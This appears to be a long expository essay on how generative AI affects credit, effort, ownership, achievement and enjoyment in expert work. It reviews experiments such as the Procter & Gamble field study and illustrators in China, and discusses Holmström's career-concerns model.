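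Relying on AI should hardly have counted against anyone, because workers would have the AI system next time as well. But the scorers took off 0.36 points for every percentage point of reliance and added about one point for every percentage point of accuracy. With 50 images to judge, adopting three more AI recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than getting one answer wrong. Some workers ranked above others who were 10 percentage points more accurate, because they had relied on AI less. Luck can easily change accuracy on 50 images by five or six percentage points, so the scorers had some reason to look for other signs of ability, but the penalty for reliance looks like more than sensible caution.

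There are other reasons to suspect bias. Using AI to proofread takes away almost none of a writer's creative agency, so it shouldn't reduce trust much. The amount of help AI gave also doesn't explain why women are penalized more than men for the same code, unless reviewers already doubted the women. And managers who use AI draw opposite conclusions about the same candidates from managers who don't, so at least one group must be mistaken. Non-users may overestimate how much the software does, and users have an interest in thinking that it doesn't reflect badly on anyone.

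How much unaided skill should count depends largely on what the evaluator wants to know. A hospital has good reason to care about it if its doctors must cope when the computers fail. A manager deciding on a bonus for a finished report has less reason to, and has weak grounds for calling someone "lazy" who may have spent the saved time on other work. If Aubrey's account is accurate, her manager had watched the project take more than a year and so can't claim that her case was ambiguous.

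### Why lost credit weakens effort

Losing credit can weaken effort even in experts who care only about their future salary, not what colleagues think of them. The economist Bengt Holmström's career-concerns model explains why, and *Information and Learning in Economic Theory (2022)* sets out a two-period version.

In the first year, the analyst's output is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck. Employers see the output but none of its three parts. In the second year, they pay her what they believe her ability is worth, so she works hard in the first year to make her ability look higher. This doesn't raise their estimate, because they know how much effort someone in her position will make and subtract it. But if she worked less, they would mistake the drop in output for a lack of ability.

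Her effort depends on how much weight employers give to output when they revise their opinion of her:

weight = ability variance ÷ (ability variance + noise variance)

Variance measures how widely something spreads around its average. The ability variance is large if employers know little about how good she is, and the noise variance is large if luck has a big effect on output. If both are 1, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. One more unit of output then raises her second-year pay by half a unit, and she adds effort until the extra pay is no longer worth the extra effort.

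Now suppose AI contributes to reports, and employers don't know how much it contributed to hers. If that uncertainty adds 2 to the noise variance, the weight falls from 0.5 to 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 2) = 0.25, which halves her career incentive. Her effort also halves in the simplest case, where the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort.

The analyst has less incentive to improve her reports because employers are unsure how much AI contributed, not because they think less of people who use it. If everyone knew that AI added exactly 3 units to every report, employers would subtract 3 and the weight would stay at 0.5. She would get less credit for the report as a whole, but as much as before for each improvement she made herself. A fixed AI penalty might therefore leave her effort unchanged. Deepak is worse off, because a manager who attributes everything good to AI gives him no career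 reason to improve anything.

People early in their careers have the most to lose, since employers are still finding out how good they are. For a well-known expert, the ability variance might be only 0.2. Her weight would then fall from 0.17 before AI to 0.06, a drop of 0.11 compared with 0.25 for the newcomer. Her effort presumably came mostly from other motives anyway.

In several recent models, AI makes it harder to judge people's ability. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI (2026)* reviews one by Wang, in which AI raises junior researchers' routine output but makes that output a weaker sign of talent. In another, by Cetemen and Ozdenoren, people can sell AI output on the side, effort no longer signals ability, and everyone invests too little in skill. Galdin and Silbert used data from an online labour platform to estimate that employers get worse at picking out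 the most able applicants when AI makes written applications uninformative.

But AI can also make output more informative. It might reduce the slips and bad luck that used to obscure differences between people. If it cuts the noise variance to 0.25, and employers know roughly what it contributes, the weight rises to 0.8. People may also differ widely in how well they use AI. Employers can then learn about this skill from output too, and it matters as much for future output as the old ability. If these differences add 2 to the ability variance, they exactly offset the extra noise in the main example.

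| Situation | Ability variance | Noise variance | Weight on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AI gives an unknown amount of help | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| AI gives a known amount of help and removes slips | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Unknown help, but skill with AI also varies | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |

A separate test of ability, such as an exam without AI, would make the employer's judgements more accurate but weaken the analyst's incentive to write good reports. If the test is as noisy as her output was before AI, the weight on her reports falls from 0.25 to about 0.14, because the employer has already learned much of what it wanted to know from the test. Finding out how much AI contributed to each report strengthens that incentive, because it removes the extra noise and brings the weight back to 0.5.

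### Hiding AI use, avoiding it and exaggerating it

The easiest way for employees to avoid the AI penalty is to hide their AI use. *Why your employees are lying about using AI* (Redelinghuys, 2026) cites research by the consultancy KPMG in which 57% of employees admitted hiding their AI use and presenting the output as their own work. TechRadar's *'Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up'* puts the figure at nearly a third of AI users. Differences in question wording may explain much of the gap, and people who hide their AI use from their employer may also hide it from pollsters.

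Hiding AI use can be rational. Workers lose more trust when someone else exposes them than when they disclose it themselves, so the choice depends on the risk of getting caught. In an invented example, an analyst who would lose 10 units of trust by disclosing and 25 by being exposed does better to keep quiet as long as the risk of exposure is below 40%. Many workers evidently think the risk is low. One worker in *The Fabricated Front* (2026) said that bosses wanted AI use but also writing that detection software wouldn't catch, and that so far this had always worked. A nursery teacher deleted the many dashes from AI-written observations of children because they were too obvious a sign of AI use.

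These workers often hid their AI use from managers but discussed it freely with colleagues, who could recognise it anyway. They had reasons besides reputation. One finished early and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend, and consultants on fixed-price contracts didn't want clients to know how little time the work had taken. So we can't tell from the surveys how much concealment comes from fear of the AI penalty and how much from a wish to keep the time saved.

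Freelancers have strong reasons not to disclose their AI use. According to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission (2026)*, public reviews and platform scores strongly affect whether they get more work, so they may fear that disclosure would make clients trust them less and think less of the result.

Hiding AI use harms colleagues. In the interviews for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It (2026)*, workers who concealed their use protected their reputation for expertise but kept useful techniques from their colleagues. One data analyst had assumed that only junior people like him used these tools, and was surprised to learn that his boss did too. Hidden use also adds to the noise in Holmström's model. A manager who can't tell who used AI may discount everyone's reports, including those of people who wrote every word themselves.

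Employees who are open about using AI may also get less help from coworkers. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* reports that people are less inclined to help a colleague who works with AI, because they see the colleague as dependent on it.

People may avoid using AI that would improve their work if managers can see them using it. Almog told some of his freelancers that an HR specialist would see how accurate they were and how often they had switched to the AI system's answer. The specialist's opinion affected who would be rehired at double the pay. These workers switched on 26.2% of the images and were 76.4% accurate, compared with 30.5% and 79.1% among those whose switching stayed private. They also spent about two seconds longer on their own first answers, but those answers were no better. Telling them that the specialist already knew about their good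 track record didn't help.

Almog let workers choose which strength he would emphasise in their public feedback. Among those whose reliance on AI would stay private, most chose effort or skill, and only 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement. That share rose to 25.8% among workers who expected the feedback to reveal how much they had relied on AI. They apparently feared seeming unable to make up their own minds. That impression may be especially damaging for experts, because employers pay them for their judgement.

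The engineering executive Thomas Prommer told reporters that engineers at Adidas stopped using AI when they had to attribute their work to it, because they didn't want a footnote crediting Claude on their best contributions.

*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that some other employees lie about how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. This makes sense if a manager rewards AI use itself and doesn't look closely at the results. Some firms have counted tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to see who uses AI most, and staff have responded by asking chatbots pointless questions. Amazon has since scrapped an internal leaderboard of token use, and one of its senior vice-presidents asked staff not to use AI for the sake of it.

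## When people feel that AI-assisted work is their own

Ownership, a worker's own sense that a result is their accomplishment, doesn't always match the credit other people give them. A minister may praise the policy analyst for a hospital report that the analyst feels she only proofread. Aubrey's manager told senior leaders that Aubrey had built her project in a minute with AI, but she seems never to have doubted that the work was her own.

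Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", whether or not one legally owns it. Psychologists usually measure it by asking how strongly people agree, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "The article felt like a product of my own efforts." Drawing on earlier research, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Spark and the System*, trace the feeling to having control over the work, putting something of oneself into it and knowing it intimately. The analyst gets less of all three from two days with a finished draft than she did from three weeks with the hospital data, although she may still get to know the data well if she checks the draft thoroughly.

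People also put their names to texts that don't feel like theirs. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used AI to write postcards. When AI wrote the whole message, they felt little ownership of it but didn't name the AI as the author, which researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect. *AnchoredAI* (2025) describes a follow-up in which people were more willing to credit a human ghostwriter than an AI one. The name on a report is therefore weak evidence of whether that person feels she wrote it.

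### Writing first and consulting AI second

People's sense of ownership seems to depend heavily on whether they or the AI write the first draft. Zwingmann and colleagues asked 400 people in the United Kingdom to write a short article as if they were journalists. Half wrote a draft of about 100 words themselves and could then use AI to revise it. The other half entered a title and some keywords, got a draft from the AI and could edit it. Sense of ownership averaged 5.45 out of 7 among those who wrote first and 3.97 among those who started from an AI draft. This gap of about one standard deviation is large for a psychology experiment.

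The researchers expected a wider gap for an important topic, so they assigned some people to write about teacher shortages and others about pineapple on pizza. The topic had no detectable effect on the gap. But most people finished the whole study in about eleven minutes, which gave them little time to start caring about teacher shortages.

The people who wrote first also wrote more, so this experiment can't separate the effect of order from the effect of amount. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) focused on order. They asked 60 people to think of points supporting a health claim, such as that urine doesn't help a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to come up with at least three ideas before they could open it. Those who began alone felt more autonomy and ownership and gave themselves more of the credit. They also had more ideas,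 partly because of the three-idea minimum, and their ideas were less like the AI's. This group spent about two minutes longer on the task, and the extra effort may explain some of the ownership they felt.

Even small amounts of AI help may make people feel less ownership of their work. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 graduates write an email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from an AI presented as a coach. The writers received suggestions only on request, each at most one sentence long, and could ignore them. Their sense of ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. About 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the AI. The writers found these texts easier to produce, and raters judged the cover letters about as good as the emails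 and the proposals slightly worse.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI help, because the kind of text changed too. People may feel less attached to a project proposal than to an email, however they write it. The kind of text is less likely to explain the cover letter result, because a letter about oneself should feel more personal than an email about a software partnership.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it helps if the AI imitates the writer's style. The evidence here is better because they randomly assigned people to the two versions. Those who got suggestions in their own style felt 0.43 points more ownership, even though they accepted more suggestions, which raised the AI's share of their text by about five percentage points.

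Other ways of strengthening a writer's sense of ownership require the writer to do more. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* cites findings that people feel more ownership of a story when they write longer prompts for it, and more ownership of a text when they work in the AI's suggestions by hand.

None of these experiments sampled experts. Zwingmann and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all recruited members of the public through the same online panel, although Zhang and colleagues' participants all had degrees. Experts might lose less of the feeling that the work is their own, because they can see what is wrong with a draft and take control of it, or they might lose more, because the draft bypasses a way of working they spent years developing.

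### The achievement gap

If imitating someone's style can make her feel that she wrote more than she did, the feeling of ownership isn't a reliable guide to what she accomplished. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm ask what a person must have done for a result to be her achievement. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, begin with Lee Sedol, the South Korean champion of the board game Go. He retired in 2019, three years after losing to the program AlphaGo, saying that he would not be at the top even if he became number one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

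1. Achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful.
2. An achievement is greater if the result is more valuable, if the person's own actions and not luck brought it about, if it cost her more effort, time or dedication, and if she did it freely.
3. Automation tends to reduce the value of the tasks left to people, their part in causing the result, and what the result costs them.
4. So automated work tends to offer people less achievement, and to that extent less meaning.

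The conditions in the second premise can be met to different degrees. A lottery winner bought the ticket, but she didn't achieve her wealth, because it came almost entirely from luck. Cost includes years of training as well as effort on the day, so a professional's marathon isn't less of an achievement just because an amateur finds the race harder. Making a task needlessly difficult doesn't make completing it more of an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm give freedom little weight, since someone who finishes a marathon at gunpoint has still achieved something.

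Whether the third premise holds depends on what people do alongside the machine. People who maintain it make the work possible but don't do it themselves, like a touring musician's road crew. A warehouse worker who walks a route chosen by an algorithm no longer even decides which way to go. People who direct a machine keep the largest part in the result, but even their part may be smaller than if they had done the work themselves. AlphaGo's designers, for example, didn't think of its winning moves, and some of those moves surprised them.

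Achievement doesn't always require effort. If Mozart could write an opera with little effort, nobody would think less of the opera, and finding an easier way to do something can itself be an achievement. Danaher and Nyholm accept both points and claim only that achievement typically takes effort. A better explanation of why the analyst's report is less of an achievement is probably that she contributed less to it. Mozart's ease came from his own ability, whereas hers comes from the model's, and the effort she saved is mainly a sign of her smaller contribution.

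Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, objects that losing some achievements doesn't mean that work will offer fewer overall. In his example, software that diagnoses cancer deprives specialists at leading hospitals of an achievement that took years of practice, but a doctor in rural West Virginia can now save patients she would have lost. Scripter calls this achievement spread. Doctors who spend less time on diagnosis can also put more into surgery or treatment, which he calls an achievement swap. An economist told him that statistical software had replaced laborious calculation with modelling that was still difficult but enjoyable.

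Scripter tests his own argument with an imaginary technology that lets anyone cure any disease by touch. He agrees that healing would then hardly be an achievement, however many lives it saved. He replies that real doctors will still have plenty of difficult things to do, at least in the near and middle term.

This is a good objection to any forecast that work as a whole will offer less achievement, because Danaher and Nyholm don't measure the gains against the losses. It is less help to the specialist who was proud of her skill at spotting tumours. Some of what spreads may also be good results rather than achievement. If the software finds the tumour and the rural doctor passes on the answer, the patient benefits as much as if the doctor had found it, but the doctor has done little.

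In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Tigard (2021) makes the narrower objection that achievement gaps do not mirror "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody is clearly to blame. But Tigard accepts that automation can deprive people of opportunities to achieve something at work. Another possible objection is that most great achievements belong to teams, so each member's contribution matters less. Danaher and Nyholm consider this objection and suspect that people whose tasks have become marginal will find it unconvincing.

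### Four hard cases

A research director may not run an experiment herself for years, but most scientists would still give her some credit for her laboratory's discoveries. She picks the question, notices which odd result is worth pursuing and stops the projects that are going nowhere. If this counts as an achievement when people run the experiments, it should arguably still count when software runs them. Junior researchers, however, lose a source of pride, because software now does the work of getting a difficult experiment to succeed.

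When an engineer specifies software and checks the code that AI agents write, whether the result is her achievement depends largely on how much luck was involved. Suppose two engineers each deliver a payment system that works. The first wrote down what should happen if a payment fails halfway, tested it, and sent back the code that got it wrong. The second typed a one-sentence request, saw that the program ran and delivered it. The second engineer's success is rather like a lottery win, because she would have delivered the system even if it had been broken. On Danaher and Nyholm's account, careful checking is therefore part of what makes the system an engineer's achievement, even if it feels like a chore.

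Editors work on other people's text, and they can be proud of their changes without claiming to have written the book. An editor who turns a muddled AI draft into a clear argument has also achieved something, though she achieves less as the drafts improve, even if she reads just as carefully. Nikolova and colleagues describe three small experiments by Zhang and Amos, in which 157, 166 and 379 Americans judged imagined creative jobs. Participants thought the work was less meaningful, and offered less autonomy and fewer chances to use skill, when a person wrote prompts for AI or corrected its output than when a person did everything. Because the comparison was with doing all the work oneself, the experiments don't show that editing AI output is less meaningful than editing a human author's writing.

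The doctor who signs off an AI diagnosis has the weakest claim of the four if she adds only her signature. Danaher and Nyholm describe achievement as the positive side of responsibility. This doctor has only the negative side, because she may have to answer for a wrong diagnosis but did little to earn praise for a correct one.

Her claim to the diagnosis is much stronger if she examines the patient and reaches her own conclusion before she looks at the software's. If the two match and the patient would have gotten the same treatment without her, then by Gans's calculation she made almost no difference that day. But she still worked out what was wrong with the patient, so the diagnosis can be her achievement even though nobody needed her for it.

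### Whether people still add ideas of their own

An employer may care less about how people feel than about whether they still contribute. The slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues tested this in national surveys between February and April 2025. The American and Dutch participants were members of the general public, and nearly half had no job at the time.

The researchers told participants that many people drink too little water and asked how meaningful it would be to evaluate slogans for a campaign about the problem. The average answer was about 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants then rated the same three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness, believing that either AI marketing software or a marketing professional had written them. Afterwards they rated the meaning of the task again, said how much they trusted the software or the professional to write a good slogan, and could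 suggest a slogan of their own.

| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning (7-point scale) | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09* |
| Share who offered a slogan (percentage points) | −0.5 | −4.4* | −3.4* |
| Trust in the author's creativity (5-point scale) | −0.48* | −0.31* | −0.38* |

Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5% level. The last column isn't a simple average of the other two because the American figures are weighted to make the sample resemble the population and the combined figures aren't.

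The AI label reduced how meaningful people found the task by about 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect that appears only when the two samples are combined. Meaning also fell among people who thought a professional had written the slogans, by 0.13 points in the United States and 0.47 in the Netherlands. In the Dutch sample, rating slogans about water evidently reduced meaning more than believing that AI had written them.

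The effect on effort is more substantial. About 26% of all participants offered a slogan, so the 3.4-percentage-point fall is the 13% reduction mentioned earlier. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 6.1 points. The fall came mainly from the Dutch sample, but the difference between the countries could easily be chance (p = 0.25), so it isn't good evidence that Americans don't mind.

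Participants rated the slogans slightly lower when they believed AI had written them, but that doesn't obviously explain why they put in less effort, since a slogan they thought was worse should have left more room for a better suggestion. Nikolova and colleagues say they can't tell whether people felt less ownership of the task, worried about being replaced or had some other reason. They didn't measure ownership, and nobody in the experiment was working on a slogan of their own that AI had altered. An expert whose own report AI has altered could react considerably more strongly.

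Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found a seemingly opposite effect, in which people put in more effort after being told that AI had written a story. They recruited 654 Americans online, again from the general public, to read a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written it in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half the participants were told that ChatGPT was the author, and the others had good reason to think it was Brown.

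The story broke off in the middle. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying text to read it. The label made almost no difference to either offer, although people who knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower. Those willing to copy for at least a minute read the ending and then copied text for one minute. Those in the AI group copied 19.4% more words (p = 0.019).

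The two experiments measured different kinds of effort. Abel and Johnson's participants copied text, which takes concentration but no ideas, in return for an ending they had chosen to read. People who weren't interested enough had already dropped out of the comparison, and those who stayed for a story by ChatGPT may have been unusually keen. Nikolova and colleagues asked for a new idea, offered nothing in return, and included all their participants in the analysis.

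Both results could therefore be true of the same person. The analyst might work through a list of corrections to an AI draft as fast as ever and still stop suggesting better questions for the report to answer. A manager who counted only the corrections would miss the change.

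## Enjoyment, skill and autonomy in tasks shared with AI

A person can feel that a finished report is her own and still have found the hours she spent on it dull. The policy analyst used to spend most of her time writing and only occasionally reviewed a colleague's draft. Now that a model writes the first version in an hour, she spends most of her time reviewing its drafts.

Reviewing takes much the same knowledge as writing, but it offers fewer moments of achievement. When the analyst worked out that one booking system was causing the delays, she knew she had found something. When she checks a draft, success may mean finding nothing wrong. Readers don't see the errors she corrects, but any she misses stay in the report under her name. Some people will still prefer reviewing, especially those who dread a blank page.

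Self-determination theory would trace a loss of enjoyment here mainly to competence and autonomy. AI can strengthen one of these while weakening the other.

### Competence and autonomy

To feel competent, the analyst needs some sign that she is good at her work. Working with a model that writes well can make her feel less competent even if the report improves, because she compares herself with the model. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people who wrote with a language model lost confidence in their own ability as they worked, while their trust in the model grew. The researchers suspect that the model's consistently good text made the writers think less of themselves.

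The writers whose confidence fell had relied heavily on asking the model to edit their text, while those whose confidence recovered had more often asked it for a review. The writers chose what to ask for, so insecure people may have wanted more editing. But the pattern fits the idea that people stay more confident when they write and the AI comments than the other way round.

Autonomy depends on choice. The analyst can change an AI draft, but she needs a reason to overrule it, whereas with a blank page she would have to make the choices herself. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) compared two groups who wrote with AI, one of which got more personalised help based on highlighted passages. That group relied on the AI more, edited less actively and felt less autonomy. The two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction, which may mean that people don't always mind having fewer choices,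 though the groups were small.

AI can also give people more choices. In *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, people who made art with AI felt more agency, the sense of influencing how the work developed, than people who left everything to the AI or worked without it. People who worked without AI felt the most ownership. Presumably the AI let its users try ideas they couldn't have carried out themselves. The analyst might likewise test four explanations for the delays in the time that one used to take, which would give her more choices than before even though she felt less skilled.

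### Boredom on the next task

The best-known experiments on AI and enjoyment found that people enjoyed work less after they stopped using AI. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes four online experiments with 3,562 people. Each person did two work tasks in a row, such as writing a Facebook post, a performance review or an email. Some did the first task with AI and the second alone. A control group did both alone, so any boredom caused by tiredness or a dull second task would show up there too.

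*Is your super helpful generative AI partner secretly making your job boring?* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the last experiment added two groups. One worked alone and then with AI, and the other used AI both times. Participants rated their sense of control, motivation and boredom after both tasks.

People did better work with AI, but when they then did a second task alone, they performed no better than people who had never used it. They also enjoyed that task less. *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated*, the researchers' summary for managers, reports that intrinsic motivation fell by 11% on average and boredom rose by 20%, while the ratings of people who worked alone throughout stayed fairly steady. On a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would take someone from 5 to about 4.5. A 20% rise in boredom may be no larger in points, since it would take someone from 2.5 to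 3.

Headlines often leave out that the boredom occurred on a task done without AI. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) mentions this in the text, but the rest of its headline says that AI makes "employees bored with their jobs".

Participants' sense of control fell while they used AI and recovered when they worked alone, so on the second task they felt more in control but less motivated. The researchers' explanation is partly that AI reduces motivation by reducing control. This might explain boredom while using AI, but it doesn't easily explain boredom after people regain control.

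A simpler explanation is contrast. If AI makes the first email easy, writing the second without it may feel tedious by comparison, without any lasting loss of interest in writing. But contrast may not be the full explanation, because Gülen reports that motivation also fell when people went from working alone to working with AI.

A newer experiment supports the contrast explanation for people who let AI do most of the work. In *Relying on AI at work reduces self-efficacy, ownership, and meaning*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave 269 people writing tasks like those in their jobs. Participants who used AI passively, copying its answers, at first enjoyed the work more and were more satisfied, but these gains reversed when they went back to writing without AI.

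Passive users also felt nearly 20% less ownership and found the work about 10% less meaningful, according to Penn State, where Yin works. People who used AI to develop their own ideas had scores similar to those for work done without AI. Passive use made the work more pleasant but less meaningful, at least at first, so a manager who asked only whether staff liked the tool would get a misleadingly good answer.

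### Illustrators who stopped earlier

Few of these experiments test people on a craft they have trained in. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, for which they asked 219 professional and student artists in China to illustrate two passages each from well-known novels. The average age was 23 and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design, so many were at the start of their careers.

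All the artists made their first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use an image generator and the other 51 again worked without one. They had up to 150 minutes per picture, and the best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. The artists recorded themselves working, and the researchers took a snapshot from the recordings every 15 minutes. Experts who didn't know which artists had used AI scored each snapshot out of 100.

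With AI, the pictures reached an average of 53 points in 15 minutes, compared with an hour without it. Further work with AI produced no detectable improvement after about an hour, whereas pictures made without it kept improving for about two hours. Access to AI shortened the average session by 24 minutes. Average quality rose by 0.15 standard deviations, which could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

Chen and colleagues call this a loss of motivation, but they didn't report whether the artists enjoyed the work less. They inferred motivation from when people stopped, and someone can stop earlier without caring any less. Suppose an illustrator keeps going as long as the next quarter of an hour will add at least 2 points. In this example, only the scores of 53 come from the study:

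- Without AI, her picture reaches 53 after an hour. The next six quarter-hours add 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 points, so she works until the time limit and finishes on 69.
- With AI, her picture reaches 53 after 15 minutes. The next three quarter-hours add 6, 4 and 2 points. Another would add only 1, so she stops after an hour on 65.

The artist's picture is 4 points worse and she has saved an hour and a half, but her standards are the same. The data partly support this interpretation. Artists were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had brought little improvement, and that relationship was about as strong with AI as without it.

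But the artists also seem to have stopped more readily with AI, even when their pictures were improving at the same rate. The researchers' estimates imply that once a picture had stopped improving, artists in the group offered AI had a 17% chance of stopping before the next snapshot, compared with 10% when the same people worked without it. The difference could partly reflect a loss of interest, but the estimate is imprecise, and an artist whose picture is already good has less reason to continue.

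For 36% of the illustrators, the second picture scored lower than the first. The researchers claim that AI's effect on motivation outweighed its benefits for this group, but that overstates the evidence, because about half of all the illustrators would have scored lower the second time by chance if AI had made no difference. Most of the 36% also spent less time on the second picture, which suggests that some knowingly traded quality for time.

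The clearest warning for skilled people is that earlier performance was a weaker guide to later performance among artists who used AI. Among artists who worked without AI both times, those who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who used AI, the correlation was only 0.13, too weak to distinguish from zero. Spending more time was also no longer associated with a better picture. An illustrator who has spent years learning to draw hands may feel less competent if neither her skill nor her patience shows in the result. But Chen and colleagues think the quality of the initial idea now matters more, so artists who most enjoy coming up with ideas might lose little.

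### When people only approve

Participants in Zhang and Amos's experiments expected AI to make creative work less meaningful. They only imagined the jobs, though, so they may have misjudged how the work would feel.

Hosanagar and Ahn (2026), in *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, had people do the work. Their 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story without AI on one day and another with ChatGPT on a second day. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three ways of using it:

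- In the confirmation group, the AI came up with the idea, outlined, drafted and edited the story. The students could only accept or reject what it produced, and had instructions not to offer ideas of their own.
- In the creativity group, the students came up with the idea and the outline, and the AI drafted and edited.
- In the copilot group, the students and the AI worked together at every stage.

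The confirmation group was the least satisfied. Its members rated the flexibility of the process at 5.10 out of 7 when they wrote alone and 4.31 when they could only approve. In their written reflections, they expressed less pride and less sense of partnership with the AI than the other two groups did. One student felt "super removed from the content of the story". The three groups took about equally long, so handing over all the work didn't save time.

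The students in the creativity group gave up the drafting, which is most of what people mean by writing, but expressed about as much pride as those who shared every stage with AI. This suggests that people can hand over the production work and still be satisfied, provided they keep the idea. The analyst might then be content to let a model write up her findings as long as she still decides what to investigate.

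The evidence for lower satisfaction is weaker than the students' comments suggest. When Hosanagar and Ahn compared how much each student's ratings of the writing process had changed since the first day, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The students also used ChatGPT 3.5, an old model, and complained that its stories were generic and flat. Hosanagar and Ahn expect the differences in satisfaction to persist with better models, because people want to exercise judgement. That seems plausible, but some students may simply have disliked putting their names to bad stories, and a better model would help with that.

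### Better moods at Procter & Gamble

The strongest evidence that AI can make expert work more pleasant comes from a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in the journal *Organization Science*, reports on 791 of the company's research and commercial staff, who had worked there for more than ten years on average. They spent a day in 2024 developing ideas for real problems in their own business units, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4.

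Participants rated their feelings before and after the task. Positive emotions combined enthusiasm, energy and excitement, and negative ones combined anxiety, frustration and distress. The table compares the change in each group with the change among people who worked alone without AI.

| Group | Positive emotions (standard deviations) | Negative emotions (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | +0.27* | +0.14 |
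| Alone with AI | +0.46* | −0.23* |
| Pair with AI | +0.64* | −0.24* |

Asterisks mark effects statistically significant at the 5% level. People who worked alone with AI got at least as large a lift as people who worked with a colleague. Their proposals were also 0.37 standard deviations better than those of people who worked alone without AI.

Many of these professionals kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. They may have put a lot of thought into the prompts, but the result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people enjoy AI only when they do most of the work.

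A better explanation may be that AI helped people with work they weren't trained to do, rather than taking over work they were proud of doing well. A good proposal needed both technical and commercial knowledge, and most people at the company have mainly one of the two. When people worked alone without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

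Excitement also isn't the same as intrinsic motivation, since someone may be excited about a new tool or a proposal that might impress her boss without finding the work itself more interesting. The participants had signed up partly to learn about generative AI, so those who got to use it may have enjoyed getting what they came for. The results cover a single day, with colleagues who mostly didn't know each other.

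Participants who used AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely than those without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top 10%. They may have felt less competent, or they may have assumed that everyone had AI, since nobody had told them otherwise. In that case, they had no reason to expect to stand out.

AI may also have made reviewing harder. Each participant or pair came up with five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, and participants with AI did so about 37% of the time. A random choice would have been right 20% of the time. The researchers suggest that people understand ideas less deeply when AI helped to develop them, or that AI's tendency to agree makes people less critical. If so, experts whose job shifts to reviewing may do it less well.

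*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found their work more satisfying and meaningful when they worked directly with AI as a teammate, took part in decisions and stayed accountable for the results. Those studies compared different ways of working with AI, so they don't show that work is more satisfying with AI than without it.

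An early result suggests that gains like those at Procter & Gamble can fade. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), professionals who used ChatGPT for writing tasks were more satisfied than those who didn't, but the difference was gone two weeks later. The novelty may have worn off, or one session with a chatbot may be too little to have a lasting effect on how people feel about a job.

### Whether AI takes the enjoyable tasks

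The shift from producing to reviewing matters more if AI takes over tasks that people enjoy. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, by Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, found that workers more often associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, novelty, happiness and freedom. They associated the less exposed tasks with relationships, meeting people in person and awareness of emotions. In the study, 202 American workers rated 171 tasks from 22 occupations on questions about value, well-being, status and other aspects of meaningful work. The researchers kept only tasks that at least three participants knew very well.

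The researchers then extended the ratings to 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations by prompting language models to answer as workers would. The models' answers agreed moderately to strongly with the human participants' answers.

The researchers measured exposure by comparing what workers do with what AI patents describe, and counted a task as exposed if it scored above the 75th percentile. A patent shows that someone thought an invention worth protecting, but not that anyone built it, that an employer bought it or that it works well. Companies also keep some methods secret instead of patenting them, and new models can do things that older patents don't mention.

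The cut-off is also relative, so a quarter of the tasks in the index will always count as exposed, whether AI can do almost all of the tasks or almost none. The study can therefore suggest that creative tasks are more exposed than others, but not how much enjoyable work AI will soon take over. AI may also speed up an exposed task without taking it over, and a designer who gets ten rough sketches in a minute may enjoy designing more.

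The simulated ratings add less evidence than their number suggests. People rated fewer than 2% of the 10,131 tasks. Language models learn about jobs largely from what people write about them, and people often write that creative work is fulfilling. If this leads a model to rate creative tasks half a point too high, it will probably do so thousands of times, and a larger sample won't remove the error. Agreement on the 171 tasks people rated is reassuring, but the researchers chose those tasks partly because they were exposed to AI and well known to workers, so the models may do worse on obscure ones.

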